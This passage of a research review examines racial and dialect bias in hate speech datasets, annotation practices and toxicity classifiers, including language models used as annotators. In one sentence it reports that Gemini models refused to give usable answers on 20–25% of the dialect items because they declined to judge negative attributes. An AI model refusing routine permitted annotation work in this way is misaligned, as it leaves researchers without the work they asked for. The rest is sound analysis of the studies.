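In the Davidson dataset, the correlation between AAE and the label was 0.42 for "offensive" and −0.06 for "hate speech". In the Founta dataset, it was 0.36 for "abusive" and 0.14 for "hateful". In both datasets, AAE was therefore more strongly correlated with the milder of the two negative labels. This pattern would affect a website that deletes only hate speech less than one that deletes everything offensive.

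Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. Of the tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the Davidson classifier labelled 46.3% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets, which are written in the kind of English that the dialect model links with white neighbourhoods. The Founta classifier's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for white-aligned ones. Of the tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, the Founta classifier labelled 30.5% of the white-aligned ones as normal, but only 4.2% of those in AAE.

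The 46.3% is probably based on few tweets. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, divided the Davidson dataset the same way and found that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test portion hateful or offensive. That left only 49 that a classifier could wrongly flag as toxic. If some of the 97% were harmless, the false positive rate wouldn't show it, because it is calculated on the assumption that the annotators' labels are correct.

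Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on Blodgett's tweets and on a collection of 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the researchers compared average predictions instead of false positive rates. The table gives the average probability that each classifier assigned to the label.

| Classifier and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | African American authors | White authors |
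|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Davidson, offensive | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Founta, abusive | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The paper's best-known finding, that these tweets are "up to two times" more likely to be labelled offensive, comes from this comparison. The labels came from classifiers, not people. The ratio is about 2 for AAE tweets but only 1.5 for tweets by African American authors. The smaller ratio is better evidence in one way, because it doesn't depend on the dialect model and its swear words. A smaller ratio would also be expected if many Black authors tweet mostly in other kinds of English. The AAE estimate correlated at only 0.21 with authors' stated race.

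Both ratios show bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average. Sap and colleagues state this assumption and say that testing it would require a deep understanding of each group's norms about profanity.

### The same pattern in five datasets

Two datasets might share a flaw, so Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a logistic regression on each of five datasets. These were the Davidson and Founta datasets, one by Waseem and Hovy, one that feminist and anti-racist activists labeled for Waseem, and a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues.

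They ran all five classifiers on tweets by people whose language the Blodgett model classed as mostly "black-aligned" (1.1 million tweets) or mostly "white-aligned" (14.5 million).

| Training data and label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
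| Davidson, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Across all the negative labels, including spam, the classifiers flagged black-aligned tweets significantly more often in 9 of 11 comparisons. Both exceptions involved "racism", which the classifiers hardly ever predicted for either group. With this many tweets, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the ratios are more informative.

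The datasets differ in their annotators, labels and keywords, so a peculiarity of one project is unlikely to explain the pattern. But the five comparisons aren't fully independent, because they all use the same dialect estimates. If the dialect model misclassifies swearing as AAE, that error affects all five.

### Is it the dialect or the words?

The main objection to these results, which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber raise themselves, is that AAE tweets may contain more words that annotators reasonably find offensive. The n-word with an "-a" ending, the form that many Black speakers use among themselves, appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. "B\*tch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively.

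They repeated their experiment on tweets that all contained the same word. Among tweets with the n-word, the Davidson classifier labelled 57.8% of the black-aligned ones hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones, so the gap reversed. It labelled nearly all the rest offensive in both groups, so a tweet's other words affected which label it got but barely affected whether it was flagged. Among tweets with "b\*tch", however, the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned ones hateful, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

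These two words can't explain most of the original gap. The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. If it flagged every tweet containing either word, and no tweet contained both, the words would add 3.95 points to the black-aligned rate and 0.65 to the white-aligned rate. That difference is 3.3 of the 13.8 points, about a quarter. Other swear words could account for much of the remainder.

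Sap and colleagues ran a similar check on the annotators' labels, recalculating the correlations without the tweets that contained a particular word. Without the n-word, the correlation between AAE and "hateful" in the Founta dataset fell from 0.14 to 0.05, so most of it was due to that one word. The correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, to 0.38, and dropping any other single word didn't remove it. But they dropped only one word at a time, so swear words as a group might still explain the result. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.67 in the same dataset between the presence of a swear word and a toxic label, nearly twice the figure for AAE.

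Harris and her co-authors tested swear words as a group. They trained one BERT model on the Davidson dataset and another on the Founta dataset, and ran both on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the n-word.

| Classifier and label | All 50,000 AAE tweets | Tweets with swear words | Same tweets, words replaced |
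|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Davidson, offensive | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, abusive | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, hateful | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The replacements made a large difference, especially to the "hateful" label, but the classifiers still flagged more than half of the reworded tweets. That share isn't a measure of bias against dialect, because when Harris and colleagues read 50 of the reworded tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Some of the tweets may also have been rude without swearing. Bose, Pandey and Fund, who repeated this part of the study in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect but found its size depended on how they chose the replacements.

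Harris and colleagues also looked for phrases typical of four kinds of AAE grammar, such as "he be" and "they done". The Davidson classifier labelled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each category offensive, close to the 28.5% for all the AAE tweets. They conclude that grammar appears to have little effect.

This is weak evidence about grammar, because every tweet in the comparison was likely to be in AAE. It shows that an AAE tweet with a habitual "be" fares no worse than an AAE tweet without one. Testing whether the grammar itself matters would require comparing the same message in AAE and in standard English, as Harris and her co-authors recommend for future work. Their list of AAE phrases also includes "gonna" and "wanna", which Americans of every background use.

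*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) tests six toxicity and sentiment tools on tweets, YouTube content and transcripts of spoken interviews, and controls statistically for grammar, types of words and meaning. Speakers who used many African American English expressions still received substantially higher toxicity scores when they talked about nearly the same subject.

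Much of the bias comes from particular words, but it is still harmful. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap and colleagues report that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 0.95 and the second 0.06. A classifier that reacts only to the word "ass" still treats speakers of AAE worse, because it penalises an ordinary way of referring to someone. Controlling for such words removes part of the dialect from the comparison.

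Some tweets in AAE are abusive, however, and a swear word in one of them may be part of the abuse. None of these studies has labels from AAE speakers that would show how many of the flagged tweets are harmless, so the evidence establishes a large difference in treatment but not exactly how much of it is error.

### Telling annotators about the author

Annotators in these projects usually saw only the text of a tweet. Sap and colleagues tested whether telling annotators about a tweet's dialect or author would change their answers. They recruited three separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to rate 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets. Five workers in each group rated each tweet.

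The 110 workers in the control group saw only the tweet. The 143 in the dialect group also saw the dialect an AI system had assigned to it. The 81 in the race group read that the author was, for example, "likely Black/African American", which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. About three quarters of the workers were white. All the workers answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The results for AAE tweets follow.

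| Group | "Yes, offensive to me" | "Yes, could offend anyone" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Control | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Told the dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Told the likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", the average for "could offend anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both of the other groups, and the average for "offensive to me" fell from 0.33 to 0.25 in the race group. These drops were statistically significant, but the smaller fall in "offensive to me" in the dialect group was not.

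Besides learning the dialect or race, workers in both groups read in their instructions that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people say them. The race group also saw two example posts by Black authors, one with each expression, both marked as not toxic. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing who is speaking from the effect of being told how to judge certain words. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may also have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

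The 81 workers in the race group gave 6,755 sets of answers, an average of about 83 each. A few unusually strict or lenient workers could therefore affect the averages, which makes the difference between groups less certain than it would be if each set of answers came from a different person.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, conclude from the experiment that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text. That is right in that the same tweets got different labels. But Xia and colleagues go further, reporting an assumption that the original labels were wrong because workers who knew the dialect didn't repeat them. The experiment doesn't establish this, since it had no correct answers to compare either set of labels with.

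Labeling fewer tweets as offensive does not necessarily make the labels more accurate. In an invented example of 100 tweets in African American English (AAE), 20 are abusive and 80 are harmless.

| | Control group | Told the dialect, good outcome | Told the dialect, bad outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abusive tweets flagged | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Harmless tweets flagged | 27 | 15 | 23 |
| All tweets flagged | 45 | 33 | 33 |
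| Correct labels | 71 | 83 | 67 |

The number of flagged tweets falls from 45 to 33 whether the workers stop flagging harmless tweets or mostly excuse abuse, but in the second case their labels become less accurate. The people harmed by this may well be Black too, as Harris and colleagues point out that Black women and Black LGBT people also face harassment from within the Black community.

The good outcome is more plausible for tweets like "I saw his ass yesterday", where the new information corrects a misunderstanding. In a proper test, AAE speakers would label the tweets first, and researchers would then count both kinds of error. Workers would also have to judge whether each tweet is abusive rather than whether it offends them.

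### Correcting the data or the classifier afterwards

Re-annotating a dataset is expensive, so several researchers have tried to fix the classifier instead. Xia and colleagues trained theirs against an adversary, a second program that predicts whether a tweet is in AAE from the classifier's internal representation of it. The classifier learns to predict toxicity while keeping the adversary's predictions no better than chance.

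On the Founta dataset, this reduced the classifier's false positive rate for "abusive" on AAE tweets from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell by about one point. On the Davidson dataset, the corresponding rate for "offensive" rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues attribute the increase to the shortage of AAE tweets labeled harmless.

Zhou and colleagues tried two other approaches on the Founta dataset. In one, they trained a classifier alongside a deliberately biased model, so that the classifier would learn to rely on other information. In the other, they trained classifiers on only a third of the data, chosen to weaken the misleading patterns. The classifiers still flagged AAE too often.

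Zhou and his co-authors got better results by changing the labels. They had the language model GPT-3 translate tweets labeled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This reduced the bias. Turning "his ass" into "him" corrects a mistaken label, but if GPT-3 softened a real insult, an abusive tweet could be relabeled harmless. They present the method only as a proof of concept.

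Results elsewhere are mixed. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) report that combining classifiers, including one specialised in AAE, substantially reduced the bias with little loss of performance. Iftimie and Zinn (2025), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, applied simple corrections to a newer type of classifier and found that success depended heavily on the method. However, researchers usually measure performance against the existing gold labels, so a drop may partly reflect mistakes in those labels.

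### Language models as annotators

Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't avoid the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. He wrote 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration in standard English, then rewrote each with AAE features such as habitual "be", omitted "are" and double negatives. Both versions of each message made the same claims, and the models weren't told which dialect they were reading.

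Eighteen of the 19 models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 labeled the AAE versions angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points.

This is the matched comparison missing from the study by Harris and her co-authors. It suggests that grammar can affect a toxicity label even when the message stays the same. It doesn't show that the bias is specific to AAE, since "ain't" and "-in'" for "-ing" are also common in other informal English. A third version in informal white-aligned English would have helped to separate bias against AAE from bias against informal English in general.

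There are other reasons to be cautious about the 9.1-point gap. Törnberg doesn't report how many models had a statistically significant gap for toxicity. The agreement of 18 models is weaker evidence than it seems because they were all tested on the same 20 pairs, and a few badly matched pairs could skew the results for all of them. The messages were confrontational, so the gap might be smaller for a friendly greeting. The Gemini models gave no usable answer to between 20% and 25% of the dialect questions, mostly because they refused to judge negative attributes.

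Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing a small sample of a model's labels with human labels, is unlikely to reveal such a bias. If the human annotators are also harsher on AAE, the model will look accurate because its labels match theirs.

Tests that vary names instead of dialect can also miss bias against AAE speakers. In a separate experiment, Törnberg inserted different first names into otherwise identical introductions. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3.1 points. When he changed the dialect instead, all 19 rated the AAE speaker less hireable, by an average of 30.5 points.

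## Why the tone of the words decides the label

People can tell a quotation from an attack when they read carefully, as the trained annotators who checked HateCheck's sentences did. Yet ordinary annotation produces labels like the one on the football tweet. Each step in building a dataset either draws attention to the offensive word or removes evidence of what its author meant. Experiments show that missing context and the layout of the answer sheet change labels, and that classifiers rely on single words. The effects of keyword searches, question wording and majority voting are plausible, but they are supported mainly by reasoning and arithmetic.

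### Searching for offensive words

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful. At that rate, a random sample of 25,000 tweets would contain fewer than 750 hateful ones. Searching for offensive words is much cheaper than random sampling, which requires paying people to read all the other tweets too.

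It also means that most texts look offensive. *HateCheck* reports the final labels for the 24,783 tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected with Hatebase's list: 5.8% hateful, 77.4% offensive and 16.8% neither. A worker who answered "offensive" every time without reading would have matched the gold label on 77% of the tweets, so high agreement doesn't show that the workers read carefully. Some apparently didn't, since the majority labelled a tweet about how "curiosity is a b\*tch" as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues suggest that they may have thought curiosity was a person.

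The harmless tweets in the dataset provide little contrast. Those that the classifier labeled with the most confidence contained words such as "bird" and "charlie", which are on Hatebase's list although people seldom use them hatefully. An annotator or classifier could learn to pass such tweets without learning that a real slur can appear in a harmless sentence.

Rahman and colleagues built a dataset without a keyword list. They used classifiers trained on five older datasets to score a large random sample of tweets, then gave annotators a selection of those that at least one classifier had scored above a threshold. The annotators found 14.1% of the final 4,999 tweets hateful. Existing hate speech detectors did far worse on this dataset than on their usual tests, as one would expect if they had learned the vocabulary of the keyword lists. But the new dataset also had different guidelines,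 which could account for part of the drop.

Keyword searches can't be the whole explanation. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) notes that the Founta dataset didn't start from a list of offensive terms, yet the BERT model trained on it flagged two thirds of HateCheck's quotations. Kurrek and her co-authors did search for slurs, but they gave annotators a category for harmless uses, and the annotators put many comments in it.

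### Removing the speaker and the conversation

Annotators see the text without its author, its audience or the comments before it. The label for a reclaimed slur can depend on the author alone, as it did when annotators judged the same posts under two imagined authors. Several research groups have tested how much the conversation affects the label.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, listed ten public datasets and found that in seven of them the annotators had seen no context. They then gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of workers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Three workers in each group judged each comment.

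The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic with context and four became harmless. "Great argument!" looks friendly on its own, but it answers a comment calling someone "inherently stupid". In the other direction, workers without context labelled a comment toxic because it asked "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" The previous comment had said people might misinterpret a flame on a gay pride emblem, and the writer was asking how.

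Some of the 13 labels might have changed anyway, because two groups of three people will disagree about some comments even when they see the same thing. The nine-to-four split could also easily be chance. Pavlopoulos and colleagues got clearer evidence about the direction of the change from a larger comparison, in which workers judged 10,000 comments without context and 10,000 others with it.

Menini and colleagues found the opposite on Twitter. They had workers label 8,018 tweets from the Founta dataset with the preceding tweets visible, and about three months later had the same pool of workers label them without that context.

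| Comparison | Toxic or abusive without context | Toxic or abusive with context |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 250 Wikipedia comments | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 10,000 Wikipedia comments per group | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Menini and colleagues, 8,018 tweets | 18% | 10% |

The difference probably comes from how people write on the two sites. Friends swear at each other on Twitter, and the earlier tweets show that they are friends. Wikipedia's editors mostly avoid swearing, so context more often reveals that a polite comment was sarcastic.

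Menini and colleagues also measured the correlation between swear words and the "abusive" label. It was 0.77 when workers saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they also saw the conversation. Part of that drop is expected, because workers labelled fewer tweets abusive when they saw the conversation, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two things becomes rarer. But if context had removed the same share of abusive labels at random, the correlation would have fallen only to about 0.54, so context must have made the workers rely less on swear words. This is the best evidence that annotators base the label on the words when they have no context.

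Tweets in long conversations seem to be milder to begin with. Without context, workers labelled 20% of tweets abusive if they followed one other tweet and 14% if they followed six or more. With context, the rates were 12% and 6%, so the lower rate in long conversations does not show that context helped more there.

In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) examined the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed. In 81% of them the label had gone from toxic to non-toxic, often because the swear words were only there for emphasis. One of the three researchers judged that the context had been necessary in 55% of cases. In another 31%, the workers had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and in 14% the tweet was unclear either way.

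So context was necessary for about 7% of all the tweets. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar figure for 10,000 comments on news sites. The toxic or non-toxic label changed for 5.3% of them when annotators were shown the previous comment, though the two sets of labels came from different annotators.

Those percentages sound small because most comments are obviously harmless with or without context. The share of toxic labels that depend on context is much larger. In the Twitter data, workers called 1,472 tweets abusive in isolation, and about 870 of those (59%) lost that label when the workers saw the conversation.

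None of these studies counted quotations, and context may matter less for them than for banter. "Two men called me an f-word on the bus last night" can be understood without context, and so can the football tweet, which ends with a demand to change the team's name. An annotator who gets these wrong has overlooked evidence in the text. Context is more useful when a writer leaves out the quotation marks. Xenos and colleagues imagine a moderator who sees the comment "Keep the hell out" and doesn't know that it answers a question about the title of a film.

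Annotators also don't always read the context they get. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore all of the comments. The researchers had to add a question about the previous comment to make sure workers looked at it.

### The question and the answer sheet

The question can direct attention to the words even when the text makes the author's meaning clear. For example, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper on the language model Gopher, showed the model a comment and asked, "Does the above text contain rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable language?" The model had to answer yes or no.

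The bus victim's story contains such language, but its author isn't insulting anyone. A careful annotator could therefore answer "yes" to this question and "no" to one about the author.

The researchers adapted the question from earlier work and say they didn't try to improve it, so their results can't show how much its wording matters. Survey research suggests that it probably does matter. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites the classic finding that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements. But a small change in the wording of an opinion question is different from replacing a question about words with one about their author.

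Kern and colleagues tested whether the layout of the answer sheet affects the labels. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts for labelling 3,000 of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected. Everyone got the same definitions and examples. One layout put "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on a single screen, where annotators could tick both of the first two. The other four asked about hate speech and offensive language separately, in different orders.

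Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech on the single screen. They marked 33.5% when they judged all their tweets for hate speech first and then went through them again for offensive language. The share marked offensive ranged from 51.6% on the single screen to 59.0% when they judged all their tweets for offensive language first. Since annotators were grouped at random and saw the same tweets, the layout must have caused most of these differences.

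None of the five layouts had a box for "quotes or reports offensive language", so the experiment shows that answer sheets affect labels, but not that a missing box causes people to label quotations as abuse. That still seems likely. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) observes that most research only classifies posts as abusive or not. An annotator with only those two options must either suggest that nothing in the bus victim's comment is upsetting or put him in the same category as the men who shouted at him.

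### Outvoting the annotators who noticed

Suppose five annotators read a comment that quotes a slur. Each has a 0.4 chance of recognising the quotation and labelling the comment harmless, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five of them recognise it, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

So the majority is right only about 32% of the time, less often than a single annotator. If each annotator instead has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Adding annotators increases the difference.

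| Number of annotators | Majority right, if each has a 0.4 chance | Majority right, if each has a 0.6 chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |

Researchers usually hire several annotators so that majority voting cancels out individual mistakes, but if most people would get the answer wrong, voting cancels out the correct answers instead. In the example with five annotators, each with a 0.4 chance of recognising the quotation, at least one recognises it 92% of the time. But 60% of the time only one or two do, and they are outvoted, so the gold label is the same as if nobody had.

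The calculation assumes that the annotators' errors are independent, but they aren't. All five read the same guideline and see the same slur, and they may share beliefs that affect how they judge it. In the extreme case, all five always give the same answer, and the majority is right as often as one annotator would be. Correlated errors make voting less harmful when each annotator has a 0.4 chance of being right and less helpful when each has a 0.6 chance. Hiring more people of the same kind also achieves less than it would if their errors were independent.

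Correlation also makes the errors harder to find. With independent annotators and a 0.4 chance, nearly nine in ten wrong gold labels have at least one dissenter, so a researcher could find most of the mistakes by rereading the disputed comments. If the five annotators always agree, every wrong label is unanimous, and this check finds none of them.

The 0.4 is invented, and the real figure surely varies from comment to comment. For HateCheck's sentences it must have been close to 1, since at least four of five trained annotators chose the intended label almost every time. It could be lower for a hurried worker looking at the football tweet. Voting can explain why a dataset mislabels such texts more consistently than individual annotators would, but not why an individual would mislabel them.

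### How a classifier learns the shortcut

Training on these labels favours classifiers that ignore quotation. Imagine 1,000 training comments that contain a slur, of which 900 are attacks and 100 are quotations. Annotators label all the attacks correctly, but the majority vote is wrong on 68 of the quotations, as in the example with five annotators who each have a 0.4 chance of labelling a quotation correctly. A classifier that flags every slur matches 968 of the gold labels, while one that classifies every comment correctly matches only 932.

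Classifiers also learn shortcuts from words that aren't insults. Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. *SS-BERT* (2021) summarises the explanation researchers proposed: words for social groups appeared much more often in toxic training comments than in harmless ones, so the classifiers treated the words themselves as signs of toxicity. The researchers added harmless comments containing those words to correct the imbalance. Later researchers found that BERT also gave such words too much weight and the words around them too little.

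The same correction would be harder for slurs. Anyone can find thousands of harmless comments containing "gay", but harmless comments containing the f-slur are rarer, and annotators may already have labelled many of them hateful.

The four systems HateCheck tested correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues, who point out this contrast, think the systems had seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but few affectionate slurs. This is plausible, although nobody retrained the systems with more affectionate slurs to check.

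When Harris and her co-authors replaced swear words with milder words, the classifiers flagged substantially fewer tweets, which is more direct evidence that single words change a classifier's output.

Retraining doesn't necessarily remove the association. A later version of Perspective rated far fewer of the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts as toxic, but *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that around 200 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Among those, the scores seemed to rise most for openings that contained slurs.

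Language models can have a similar bias without learning it from a large set of toxicity labels. The Gopher researchers gave their largest model only 20 labelled comments, half of them toxic, and tested it on 10,000 others. They used a measure from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) to compare harmless comments about a group with toxic comments that didn't mention it. The model often failed to rate harmless comments about Muslims as less toxic than toxic comments that didn't mention them. With so few labels, it probably picked up most of this association from its general training text. Correcting the annotators' mistakes would not have been enough to remove it.

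Gopher is an old model, but some current systems have the same problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two recent models built for moderation, on harmful and harmless texts, many of them similarly worded, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the systems judge texts by their vocabulary and surface form. The results fit that conclusion, but a system could also do badly because it doesn't understand the language well.

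### Whether these labels are errors at all

One could argue that the annotators are right and their critics have misunderstood the label. If a toxic comment is one likely to make people leave, an annotator can flag the bus victim's story without accusing him of anything. She is predicting that some readers will find the word unpleasant enough to stop reading, and she may well be right.

This defence works as long as everyone who uses the label keeps to that meaning. If a forum wants to put a warning over comments that could upset people, a quoted slur should count, and an annotator who marked only insults would be doing the job badly. The label is still only a guess about other people's behaviour, and the forum could check it by seeing who leaves.

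The defence doesn't cover datasets about hate speech. The label on the football tweet, for example, is wrong by Davidson and colleagues' own definition.

The same defence would apply to "I am a gay man", which is likely to make people leave a discussion if some readers leave whenever a man says he is gay. The early classifiers would then have been right to label that sentence toxic, and more comments would count as toxic on sites with more prejudiced readers. Perspective's published definition avoids this by also requiring something like rudeness, but that requirement excludes the bus victim's story too. A defender can either drop the requirement and accept that "I am a gay man" may be toxic, or keep it and admit that the label on the victim's story is a mistake.

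The defence fails when somebody uses the labels to find hate speech, which happens regularly. *Digital Guardians* (2025) quotes the definition about leaving a discussion, but tests whether Perspective and other tools can detect hate speech in readers' comments on German newspaper sites. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) averages five of Perspective's scores, chosen as the closest in concept to hate speech. One of the five is profanity, so a quoted slur could raise the average even if the person quoting it was objecting to it.

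*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) points out that Perspective's users have to accept its definition of toxicity because they have no way to change it.

Suppose a website removes every comment with a toxicity score above 0.8 under its rule against hate speech, and the bus victim's story scores 0.85. The annotators whose labels trained the model were asked whether comments like his might make someone leave. The website tells the victim that he broke that rule, although nobody judged that he had expressed hatred.

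## Adding labels for quotation, counter-speech and reclamation

One possible fix is to give annotators more labels, such as one for reports of abuse. Several research groups have built datasets with such labels. Annotators apply some of them fairly consistently, but counter-speech and reclaimed slurs are rare and hard to agree on. Researchers also often merge the new labels again before training a classifier.

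### What the new labels distinguish

Kurrek and colleagues label how a slur is used in a comment. They take three of their four categories from Hom's philosophical work. A slur is derogatory if it conveys contempt for a person or group. It is appropriative, or reclaimed, if members of the targeted group use it for their own purposes and it loses its derogatory force. The third category, "non-derogatory, non-appropriative", covers other harmless uses, such as quotation and counter-speech. The researchers added homonyms as a fourth category.

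The researchers chose 20 annotators from 412 applicants to get a mix of ethnicities, genders and sexualities, and trained them over two days. They paired each annotator with someone as demographically different as possible. When a pair disagreed, the researchers chose the label.

*Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues, 2020) labels 20,000 tweets from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic by the writer's stance. The categories are hostility towards East Asia, criticism of East Asia, counter-speech, discussion of prejudice, and neutral. "It isn't right to blame China!" is labelled counter-speech. "It's not racist to call it the Wuhan virus" is labelled discussion, though some readers would say it defends the prejudice. Two of 26 trained annotators read each tweet, and an expert settled disagreements.

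The researchers also replaced common hashtags with neutral topic markers, so that a hashtag such as #chinaflu wouldn't lead annotators to call a tweet hostile. This is a sensible precaution against labelling tweets by their vocabulary, but it wouldn't work for slurs, because the annotator has to see the slur to judge it.

A similar team built the Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD) from about 25,000 Reddit posts and comments. *Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of abuse and three kinds of harmless text: counter-speech, non-hateful slurs and neutral. The annotators read whole conversations in order and discussed every disagreement with an expert. Counter-speech has to answer actual abuse, but even a reply as mild as "Sorry but that's just factually incorrect" can qualify. "Non-hateful slurs" includes reclaimed slurs and slurs that people repeat to comment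 on or oppose prejudice.

For sexism, it is often useful to distinguish saying something sexist from telling people about it. Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of sexism-related content in 11,834 French tweets in *He said "who's gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?"*. Direct content addresses its target, as when a man tells a woman he'll never agree with her about football. Descriptive content makes a sexist claim about women without addressing them. Reported content recounts or denounces someone else's sexism, and Chiril and colleagues don't consider it sexist. A report needn't quote anybody. In one, a woman describes dozing off on the metro and waking to find a man's hand on her leg.

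EXIST, a yearly competition in detecting sexism, has a similar label called "source intention". *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) divides tweets into direct, reported and judgemental. "Direct" is broader here and includes any tweet that is itself sexist, whether or not it addresses a woman. A reported tweet shares a woman's experience of sexism, and a judgemental one condemns sexism. The competition's collection includes 10,034 tweets in English and Spanish.

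### A short decision procedure

Taken together, these schemes suggest four questions that an annotator could ask about a comment containing a slur.

1. Does the word have its insulting sense here, or is it a homonym? If it is a homonym, label it "homonym" and stop.
2. Is the writer repeating somebody else's words or claim, or discussing the word itself? If not, go to question 4.
3. Does he endorse the insult or use it to taunt someone? If so, choose "derogatory". Otherwise choose "counter-speech" if he objects to it, "report" if he recounts it, and "discussion" for anything else.
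4. Does he express contempt for a person or group? If so, choose "derogatory". If he is a member of the targeted group and uses the word without contempt, choose "reclaimed". If the answer depends on who he is and the annotator doesn't know, choose "speaker unknown".

The second question is broader than Wilson's "that word" test so that it covers indirect reports such as "Ray said that Dan is an f-word." The third covers cases like the man who quotes his grandfather's warning about f-words and adds "Wise man". Under a similar rule for their discussion category, Vidgen and colleagues count a tweet as hostility if it discusses prejudice and also supports it.

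The procedure gives these answers for the seven sentences that opened the discussion of toxicity labels.

| Sentence | What decides the label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Attack ("Nobody wants you here") | The writer expresses contempt in his own words | Derogatory |
| Direct quotation ("His exact words were") | He repeats an insult without endorsing it | Report |
| Victim's report (the bus) | He recounts what two men called him | Report |
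| Counter-speech ("Stop calling people") | He objects to the word | Counter-speech |
| In-group greeting ("Happy Pride") | The annotator doesn't know who wrote it | **No answer: speaker unknown** |
| Remark about the word's history | He discusses the word itself | Discussion |
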